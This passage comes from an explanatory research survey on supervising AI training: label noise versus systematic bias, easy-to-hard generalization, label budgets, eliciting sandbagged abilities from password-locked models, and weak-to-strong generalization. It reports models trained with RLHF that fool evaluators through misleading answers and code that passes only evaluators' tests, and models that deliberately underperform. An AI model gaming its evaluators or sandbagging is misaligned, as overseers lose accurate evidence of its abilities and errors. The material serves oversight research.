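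Collecting more labels can correct random errors, but it makes the result worse when most evaluators prefer the wrong answer. If each label independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five labels is wrong about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. If instead a false answer sounds so confident that 60% of evaluators prefer it, a majority of five is wrong about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Training pools evidence from many similar examples in much the same way, though it is not literally a vote.

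Ye and colleagues expect errors on complex tasks to be mostly systematic, since they come from failures of reasoning or social biases. In their human study, one worker who had a minute or two to explain "random forest", a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest. Other workers who don't know the term could easily make the same mistake.

A team can find out whether its labeling errors are noise or systematic by asking better-informed people to relabel a random sample. Errors that go in all directions are probably noise, but errors that mostly favor longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, are systematic. High agreement among the original evaluators does not rule out a shared bias.

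### Warning signs during training

Several measurements from these experiments can serve as warnings in an ordinary training run:

- Approval or reward keeps rising while expert checks, or ratings collected after the user has seen the outcome, stay flat or fall.
- Evaluators accept more wrong answers than before. To measure this, the team needs a set of questions with known answers, and it should not tell evaluators which version of the model they are judging.
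- Programs pass the kinds of tests that evaluators write but fail tests that the team held back. Code that becomes harder to read is a related sign.
- Reported errors become rarer, but independent checks find no more successes.
- Scores on an established benchmark fall below those of the base model.
- Answers collapse into a pattern. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which pointed them to the missing text.
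- Relaxing the charge for drift raises the reward but lowers accuracy on questions with known answers.

The wording of answers may also change. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that when models can earn reward without doing the intended task, they become indifferent to truth. The forms of this indifference it lists are empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A team could count these in a fixed sample of answers from each version of the model.

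Developers who only read a few outputs may be fooled in the same way as the evaluators. Evaluators' confidence is also a poor guide. In Wen and colleagues' question task, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete certainty after the model was trained with RLHF. Probing, which had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

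### How much better evaluation would help

These evaluators may have been rushed or badly informed, and more time, care and better instructions might remove most of the effect. The evidence that better information helps is encouraging. Accuracy rose to 72% once the model and its judge could both read the passage. In Ye and colleagues' math task, training on comparisons worked again when the judge knew the right answers.

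Liang and colleagues had the evaluator rate the chatbot after seeing what happened to the shopper. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together, even though the outcome was only a language model's simulation. The simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had told the shopper, so the chatbot could not improve its rating by making a bad product sound good. In a user study, people also got better results from chatbots trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

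There is less evidence on how evaluators' time and care affect the results. Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators and dropped the careless ones, but did not vary the time limit or compare people of different ability. Readers without a time limit had determined the right answers to the questions the evaluators saw, so more time would probably have helped on those questions. Ye and colleagues gave people 30 to 60 seconds to compare answers to everyday instructions, and the training results resembled those from simulations with reliable comparisons. That may be enough time for easy questions, but the result is weak evidence about hard ones.

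Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can backfire, as the second CUDA case shows. Lang and colleagues had more success when they built the evaluator's limited view into the training calculation. With this change, training found the best behavior in three of four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. However, they had to know exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log, which no developer knows about real people.

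Better evaluation works only if someone can get the missing information in time. A shopper soon finds out that a television lacks 8K resolution, but a flaw in a safety plan may stay hidden much longer. AI critics may help evaluators find such flaws earlier. Experts can also check the labels that the team decides are worth their time.

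## Choosing which examples to verify and label

Verifying labels takes money and expert time, so a team can verify only a small part of its data. Which examples to verify depends on who can check each kind of case and how well training on checkable cases carries over to the others. It also depends on price, because ten rough labels may be worth more or less than one verified label.

### Who can check which cases

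Suppose a team is training a model to answer questions about prescription drugs. A program can check a dose calculation almost instantly. An ordinary annotator can check whether an answer agrees with the package leaflet. If a patient has kidney disease and already takes four drugs, a pharmacist might need half an hour to decide whether a fifth is safe. Nobody can yet know whether a new combination will cause harm after twenty years.

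These differences in cost largely determine how much training the team can do on each kind of question. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts fast, cheap checks, such as unit tests and mathematical solvers, with human annotators and large-model judges, which are slow and expensive enough to limit training. A program can score every attempt the model makes, but the pharmacist can score only about 16 in a working day.

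Expert relabeling, which separates random errors from shared ones, can also help the team decide which questions to send to the expert. For each kind of question, the team records the cost and how often the annotators match the expert. It can trust the annotators' labels where they nearly always match, but it needs the expert where they often differ.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that people who have or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. For questions like these, the team needs a second expert, or another way of reaching the answer, before it can call a label verified.

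Other questions cross specialties, so no single expert can verify an answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking experts to rule answers out instead. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. Ruling out one of four options leaves three, so the team needs more of these labels than of full answers. But experts can often rule out an option correctly when they could only guess at the full answer.

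For research plans and other work that nobody can check reliably, Bowkis and colleagues suggest training the judges, having AI agents point out the important decisions in their work, and having reviewers deliberate in a structured way. They expect these measures to be inadequate because human judgment has limits that no procedure removes. Splitting the work into smaller questions may let people check some of it, though it is unclear how well this works for research.

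### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on cases people can check, in the hope that it will also answer well on cases they can't. Researchers test this on hard questions with known answers, and leave those answers out of the training data.

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were based on people or on the text: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how badly smaller models predicted the answer. The measures agreed only weakly, but the main model, Llama 2 70B, did worse on harder questions by every measure.

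The team then gave the model correctly answered examples that were either easy or hard, and tested it only on hard questions. In some runs it saw eight or ten examples in its prompt, and in others it trained on 160. The team calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

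In these experiments, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100%. For college science questions, high-school examples in the prompt worked as well as college ones, but the share recovered fell to 74% with eighth-grade questions and 57% with third-grade questions. On school math word problems, however, fine-tuning on easy examples did noticeably worse than fine-tuning on hard ones.

Ten third-grade science questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of their difficulty. One reason for caution is that the measure is a ratio, so if hard examples add only two points of accuracy, recovering the whole gap also adds only two.

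When the team assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same money on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also worked better on college science when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that, because judging a solution is easier than writing one, a reward model trained on easy problems might still recognize good solutions to hard ones. They used competition math problems graded from level 1 to 5, and gave the models solutions and answers only for levels 1 to 3. Their reward model learned to score each step of a solution.

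After reinforcement learning with the reward model, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% on 500 test problems from all levels, slightly better than the 33.0% of the previous best model, which had trained on all levels. Most of the improvement over the same model trained only to imitate solutions to easy problems came on levels 1 to 3, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5, accuracy rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems.

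The team also added hard problems to the reinforcement learning, scored only by the reward model. With one training algorithm, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 again reached 16.0%, but with another it fell from 16.0% to 10.7%. A reward model trained without verified solutions to hard problems can evidently make a model worse at those problems.

The reward model was more useful for choosing among many attempts. Sun and colleagues had models write many solutions to each problem and gave more weight to answers whose solutions scored well. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% with 1,024 attempts per problem. In a programming test, a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs. Code Llama 34B solved 10.7% of interview-level problems this way, compared with 6.0% when it answered once. On competition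 problems, it solved three of 100 instead of one.

None of these tests can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because well-educated people know the answers to the hard questions. Some of the test questions may also have appeared in the models' pretraining data, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge.

### Later results on wider gaps

Sorting questions into only two or three levels can hide how quickly the benefit fades. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used ten, and measured what models find hard instead of what people do. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and applied a method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question. The chance of a correct answer is then

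1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is two points higher has about an 88% chance.

The team fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one difficulty group at a time. The gains shrank as the test groups got further in difficulty from the training group, until some models did worse than before training. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, did well on the neighboring groups but poorly from the sixth group on. Some of the decline may come from the training itself, since the smallest groups had only about 76 questions and each model went through its group five times.

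These results contradict the 2024 findings less than they seem to, because how hard a question is for models has little to do with how hard it is for people. The number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation). Questions that are easy for people probably include many that are hard for models, so training on them may cover a wider range of difficulty than it appears to. Kordi and colleagues recommend covering that range deliberately.

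This mismatch helps a team with a small budget, because the team can look for cases that people can check but the model often gets wrong. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) found such cases the most valuable in its experiments. It trained three models on 10% of a set of school math problems, using a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. The model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all succeed or all fail. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points.

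| Problems chosen for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the model solved most often | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Middle of the range | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Random | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Those the model solved least often | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

Random choice came close to the best result for Phi-4, so the clearest lesson is not to spend the budget on problems the model already solves. Pikus and colleagues also report that training on the hardest problems was the only choice that helped with a much harder competition, but their evidence is that one model solved six of 15 problems instead of five.

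A team can't copy this selection exactly, because ranking the problems required knowing their answers. It could instead pick problems on which the model's answers vary between attempts. That would miss problems the model gets wrong the same way every time, so some of the budget should go to a random sample.

Difficulty may matter less when a stronger model supervises every answer. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher model guides a student model on answers the student writes. Students trained on grade-school problems scored within two points, on average, of those trained on very hard ones, but students trained on a varied mixture generally did better than either.

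Models can have more trouble generalizing to a new form of problem than to harder problems in the same form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems improved results on larger problems of the same form with every method except plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative, though training in two stages recovered much of it. A team that labels only short multiple-choice questions therefore has little reason to expect the model to write better long reports on the same subject.

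The largest models Kordi and Pikus tested had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Size alone may not affect the results much, since Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered about the same share of the gap in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But the data can affect them, as Canavan and colleagues found when they tested easy-to-hard methods on data where something other than truth was salient to the model.

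### Many cheap labels or a few verified ones

Once a team knows which cases it can check, it must decide how carefully to check them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) treated this as a choice between buying verified labels at $1 each and cheap labels at $0.10 each. These prices are only units, since the labels they have in mind would cost far more. The verified labels were the known answers to yes-or-no questions, and a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the cheap ones. They trained Llama 3 8B on the cheap labels first, then on verified labels for different examples.

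The table shows the best mix at each budget, averaged over three tasks where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The purchases are what each mix buys if the team spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Cheap labels | Verified labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,215 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

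With a budget of $257, the best mix had nine cheap labels for every verified one. Each set of ten cost $1.90, so the budget covered 135 sets, with $135 spent on verified labels and about $122 on cheap ones. The money was therefore split almost evenly, even though only a tenth of the labels were verified.

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three situations by budget. With very little money, the team should buy only cheap labels, because the model can't learn the task from a handful of verified ones. With a moderate budget, the team should buy cheap labels for the model to learn the task from, until more of them add little and verified labels become the better use of each dollar. With a large budget, the team should buy only verified labels, because it can afford enough of them to finish the training. If the cheap labels are more accurate, training on them alone works well, and mixing in verified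 labels matters less.

Adding two labeled examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same cost. It hardly mattered whether those two labels were right, but the labels used for training mattered much more.

A team can also let the partly trained model help choose what to verify. After training a model on the cheap labels, Mallen and Belrose tried verifying the examples on which its estimate was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the range of chance, and at larger budgets it made no difference. The team also has to pause training while experts label the chosen examples. And this method can't find errors the model has learned to make confidently, which are the errors that a shared bias among annotators produces.

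*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used a similar idea to avoid unnecessary labels. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions a strong model can answer, let the model label those itself, and used a weaker model's labels only for the rest. This method did better than existing ones on three benchmarks. It depends on the classifier correctly predicting what the model knows, and training the classifier requires some verified answers.

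Larger models seem to need fewer verified labels. On yes-or-no versions of exam questions, Mallen and Belrose found that even 1,024 verified examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten examples, but it had already received a lot of other training, so its size may not be why it needed so few.

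The exact amounts in the table will not apply to another project. The small model that supplied the cheap labels was trained on 8,000 correct answers that the budget does not count. Its mistakes may also differ from human mistakes. If annotators share a bias, the later verified labels must first correct it. Results on these tasks are also weak evidence about uses that need 99% accuracy.

A team can run its own version of the experiment with a few hundred labels. It buys two or three mixes that cost the same, trains a copy of the model on each, and compares the copies on verified cases held out of training. The budget also has to cover these test cases, just as the experiment's budget covered the examples used to decide when to stop training.

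### Bringing out an ability the model does not show

To find out how few labels are enough to bring out an ability, researchers build models that hide an ability they have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to work well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They could measure the hidden ability exactly by using the password, and they then tried to recover it by training without the password.

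On programming and math, a single complete, correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a full solution gives the model much more to learn from than one letter. An expert with only a few hours may therefore help more by writing a handful of complete answers than by marking many answers right or wrong.

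Demonstrations also worked beyond the problems they covered. Training on math problems from one difficulty level restored accuracy at the others, and demonstrations from one subject often unlocked another, even when each subject had its own password. But locked abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. When the team built the lock into a small model from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

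Training failed to recover everything in several cases:

- The demonstrations were often wrong. With answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but stayed below their hidden level, and more demonstrations did not help.
- The model could not imitate the demonstrations well. This happened when it had to explain mistakes in code.
- The demonstrations came from a kind of task on which the model had never hidden anything.
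- The team had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, and the model almost never produced one. On math, a locked model that imitated a very weak one rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

Rewarding correct answers recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but it took many more checks than learning from demonstrations did. One version ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 checks, which would be practical only with an automatic checker.

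Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. One correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every model that was sandbagging on that test, but demonstrations from tests on which the model was not sandbagging did not restore it. Training sometimes improved honest models as well, so a jump in accuracy after one demonstration does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

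Fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations was still the most widely adopted approach in 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that adjusts a few of a model's internal activations to match those seen during honest answers. In eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, about the same as fine-tuning. An adjustment derived from grade-school science questions also recovered specialist knowledge, though the right adjustment depended on how the model had come to underperform.

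In these experiments, somebody had correct answers to the test questions. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. In that case, the best substitute is a correct demonstration of an easier problem of the same kind. The math results give some hope that this works, although people had already solved even the hardest of those problems.

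### Matching the label to the case

A sensible order is to set aside verified test cases, sort the rest by who can check them, and then buy labels. Some expert time should go to cases that would fool ordinary annotators, since correct labels for those cases favor a direct translator over a human simulator.

| Type of case | Label to use | How to spend the checking budget |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | Automatic pass or fail for every attempt | Read a sample of the passing answers for signs of cheating |
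| Annotators nearly always match the expert | One annotator's label per example | Cover a range of difficulty, with few cases the model already solves |
| Annotators often make mistakes, in no particular direction | Many cheap labels, then verified labels on other examples | Compare a few mixes of equal cost before buying the rest |
| Annotators often make the same mistake | Expert labels only | Include the cases that mislead the annotators |
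| An expert can write a correct answer, but slowly | A few complete demonstrations of each kind of task | Buy more only while accuracy on the test cases keeps rising |
| Experts can rule out some answers but cannot confirm one | Labels for the answers they rule out | Ask experts from different specialties about the same case |
| The model may be holding back on a task | Correct demonstrations of that same task | Start with one, and run the same training on a model known to be honest |
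| Nobody can check the answer | No verified label | Label the closest cases that people can check, and treat accuracy on them as weak evidence about the rest |

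## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

When nobody can verify labels for the cases that matter, a team can still get labels from a supervisor less capable than the model. Mallen and Belrose got their cheap labels from such a supervisor, but they also had verified labels to correct them. Without verified labels, the model has to learn only from its supervisor's labels and still outperform the supervisor, an outcome researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

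In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure how well people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. No such models existed yet, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

### The procedure and its score

For a task such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, the procedure has six steps:

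1. Split the training examples into two halves, keeping related questions together.
2. Fine-tune a small model on the first half with ground-truth labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
3. Have the supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct, and nobody removes its mistakes.
4. Fine-tune a large base model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
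5. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.
6. Test all three models on new questions with known answers.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that equals its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. A student that scores 56%, below its supervisor, gets −0.2.

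Like the ratio that Hase and colleagues used for easy and hard examples, PGR can make a tiny gain look large, so readers also need the three accuracies used to calculate it. PGR also doesn't account for how well the large model did before training. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model with no puzzle training. Comparing these students only with their supervisors would not show that the supervisors' labels had made them worse.

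### Results on language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modeling, in which the model predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

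| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps between the models | Intermediate supervisors |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

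Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language benchmarks but less of it on chess. The low scores on reward modeling were the most worrying for developers, because assistants learn from the same kind of preference data.

For chess, the team added intermediate-sized models between the weak supervisor and the strong student. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labeled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped the largest students most. It gave only small gains on language benchmarks in early tests and none on reward modeling.

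For reward modeling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. They wanted to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the student before it saw any weak labels. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. No single change worked on all three tasks, and Burns and colleagues presented the changes as proofs of concept that were not ready to deploy.

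### The confidence loss

Plain training pushes the student toward the supervisor's label even when the label is wrong and the student would have been right. The confidence loss lets the student hold on to its own answer. For each question x, training pushes down the quantity

(1 − α) · CE( f(x), f_w(x) ) + α · CE( f(x), f̂_t(x) )

The terms are:

- f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) is the probability that the supervisor gives to it.
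- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for the mismatch between the student's probability and a target.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise.
- α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets.

The first part rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, and the second rewards it for becoming more confident in its own answer. Together they act like a single target that mixes the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. Plain training would pull the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student still leans toward "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is about 0.83, so training makes the student slightly more confident.

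Once α reaches 0.5, the supervisor's label can no longer outweigh the student's own prediction on any single question, so the student needs to learn the task from the supervisor's labels before then. Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

A student could agree with itself perfectly by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the team set the threshold t so that exactly half of the questions in each batch counted as "yes". This was reasonable because the team had balanced the benchmarks so that half the correct answers were "yes". A team that doesn't know the true proportion would have to estimate it.

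With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain training. This makes sense because reinforcing a student's own answers helps only if most of them are right.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

The usual explanation is that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs and the weak labels only elicit it. Burns and colleagues found some support for this when they trained linear probes on ground-truth labels. Averaged over several language benchmarks, probes on the base model were 72% accurate. Probes on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels were 78% accurate, close to the 82% that full fine-tuning on ground truth achieved. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations.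 A team with a small stock of verified labels might therefore benefit from using them after the weak labels, as Mallen and Belrose did.

To explain why the student doesn't learn the supervisor's mistakes too, an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who expects grammatical sentences can't make sense of most typos as part of the subject, so they learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught.

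*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) formalizes a similar idea, assuming that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors. If a supervisor mislabels three of ten nearly identical questions, a student that treats all ten alike can match either the three wrong labels or the seven right ones. Matching the seven fits the labels better, so the student corrects the other three.

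### A bound on the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student should gain when the task is to predict a number. Let t be the true function, w the teacher's and s the student's. Write D(a, b) for the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over all inputs. The teacher's error is then D(w, t), the student's error is D(s, t), and their disagreement is D(w, s). The theorem is

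D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(w, s)

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement. This holds under three conditions:

- Of all the functions the student can learn, s is the one closest to the teacher's.
- The true function is also one that the student can learn.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is the case when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.

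To prove it, split the teacher's mistake into two parts, w − t = (w − s) + (s − t). Squaring both sides and averaging gives

D(w, t) = D(w, s) + D(s, t) + 2 · avg[ (w − s)(s − t) ]

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To check that, imagine moving the student a small fraction λ of the way toward the truth. Convexity guarantees that the student could learn this new function too. Its disagreement with the teacher would be

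D(w, s) + 2λ · avg[ (w − s)(s − t) ] + λ² · D(s, t)

But s is already as close to the teacher as the student can get, so this can't be less than D(w, s). For very small λ, the λ² term is negligible, so the average in the middle can't be negative. Dropping it from the first equation gives the bound.

In a small example, the gain comes from averaging the teacher's inconsistent grades. Two nearly identical essays both deserve 5 points, but the teacher gives one 8 and the other 4. The teacher's mean squared error is (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5. A student that has to grade both essays alike matches the teacher's grades best by giving each a 6. Its mean squared disagreement with the teacher is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4, so its error is at most 5 − 4 = 1, and its actual error is (6 − 5)² = 1.

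If the teacher gives both essays 8, the student also gives both 8, so their disagreement is zero and teacher and student both have an error of 9. A student that could tell the two essays apart would also fail to improve on the original grades, because it could copy the 8 and the 4 exactly. In each case, the student improves on the teacher only to the extent that it can't copy the teacher's grades.

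Real training meets the conditions only approximately. When data is limited or the student can't quite represent the truth, the bound gains extra terms, which shrink as the data grows and the student improves. These terms can be large enough to matter. In one test by Charikar and colleagues, each of eight weak models supervised a stronger one in predicting a property of molecules. For the best student, the teacher's error minus its disagreement with the student was 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07. This difference was still useful for choosing among the students, because the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. The calculation requires enough verified labels to estimate the teacher's error.

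A student's disagreement with its teacher does not by itself show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models so the better one taught the worse one, the disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

The original theorem covers squared error, while language models usually train with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy and therefore to classification. They also relaxed the convexity condition, which introduced another error term.

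Other theories rely on different obstacles to copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. It then considers a student with none of these advantages, which still cannot reproduce the teacher exactly if the teacher labels only a limited number of examples. The possible gain varies widely. For one simplified kind of network, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, and others in which the student does not improve at all.

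### When the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited data and training, plain fitting should turn the student into a copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on language benchmarks and 0.05 on reward modeling, compared with training to the end, but the team needed ground truth to find that point. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks with plenty of data, where the student first corrected labels and could then get worse with overtraining.

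How soon the student starts copying the supervisor's mistakes depends on how predictable they are. Burns and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal features. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could predict every mistake the supervisor would make, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. In another version, the team flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels because it couldn't predict which ones were wrong.

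In the most extreme test, the team made copying trivial by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A human simulator is in a similar position, except that it can predict its labelers' opinion without being told it in the prompt.

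More labels don't remove predictable errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) found in a simplified mathematical setting that a student can filter out a teacher's noise, but that what the teacher structurally cannot represent limits how well the student can do. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reached a compatible result in another framework, where plain training on weak labels did not converge on the true function.

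Larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This seems to conflict with the 2025 essay, which argues that a strong enough student must eventually learn a weak enough teacher's errors. The essay proposes giving each additional weak label less influence, so that the labels' combined effect stays limited however many the team collects. The proposal is still a sketch, and its author admits that the formal details are rushed.

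Both could be right, because the students in these experiments had little training in imitating small language models. A model supervised by people has been trained to predict human writing, so it may reproduce human mistakes much more easily. Burns and colleagues named this as one of two important differences between their experiments and human supervision.

The other difference is where the student's knowledge comes from. Pretraining data contains many questions and answers by people, probably including some very similar to those in the benchmarks. A superhuman model might have knowledge that nobody has written down, and weak labels may be less able to bring it out. According to the essay, weak-to-strong training should reach roughly the best performance found in the pretraining data, which in many fields is the level of top human experts. Anything better would have to come from another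 source, such as how neural networks happen to generalize.

Burns and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this with image models pretrained without labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. A simple classifier trained on AlexNet's labels and a stronger model's internal features reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. With another model the PGR was 0.58. So students can outperform their supervisors without training on human answers to the task. But people can recognize everything in these pictures, so the test provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has.

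### Unfamiliar data and unequal supervisors

Weak labels are especially risky when the supervisor labels data unlike its training data. For example, a supervisor trained on questions from medical textbooks might be much less reliable on doctors' hurried notes. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain training often fails in such conditions, leaving the student worse than its supervisors.

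The RAVEN method trains a strong model on labels from several weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each supervisor's labels. In tests on images, text and human preferences, it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data and did at least as well as existing methods on familiar data. It also tended to give more weight to more accurate supervisors. This weighting can help only if the supervisors make different mistakes.

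Another possibility is to use weak labels only where the student needs them. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. Lang and colleagues instead let the student label the questions it probably knows. To train a classifier to pick these questions, they had the student answer science questions from a separate benchmark and marked each answer right or wrong. If the classifier scored a new question above 0.8, they used the student's own answer. Otherwise, they used the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

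The table gives PGR for a student with 14 billion parameters, taught either by GPT-2 or by a stronger supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Science | Qwen-1.8B | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no reading | GPT-2 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Yes-or-no reading | Qwen-1.8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
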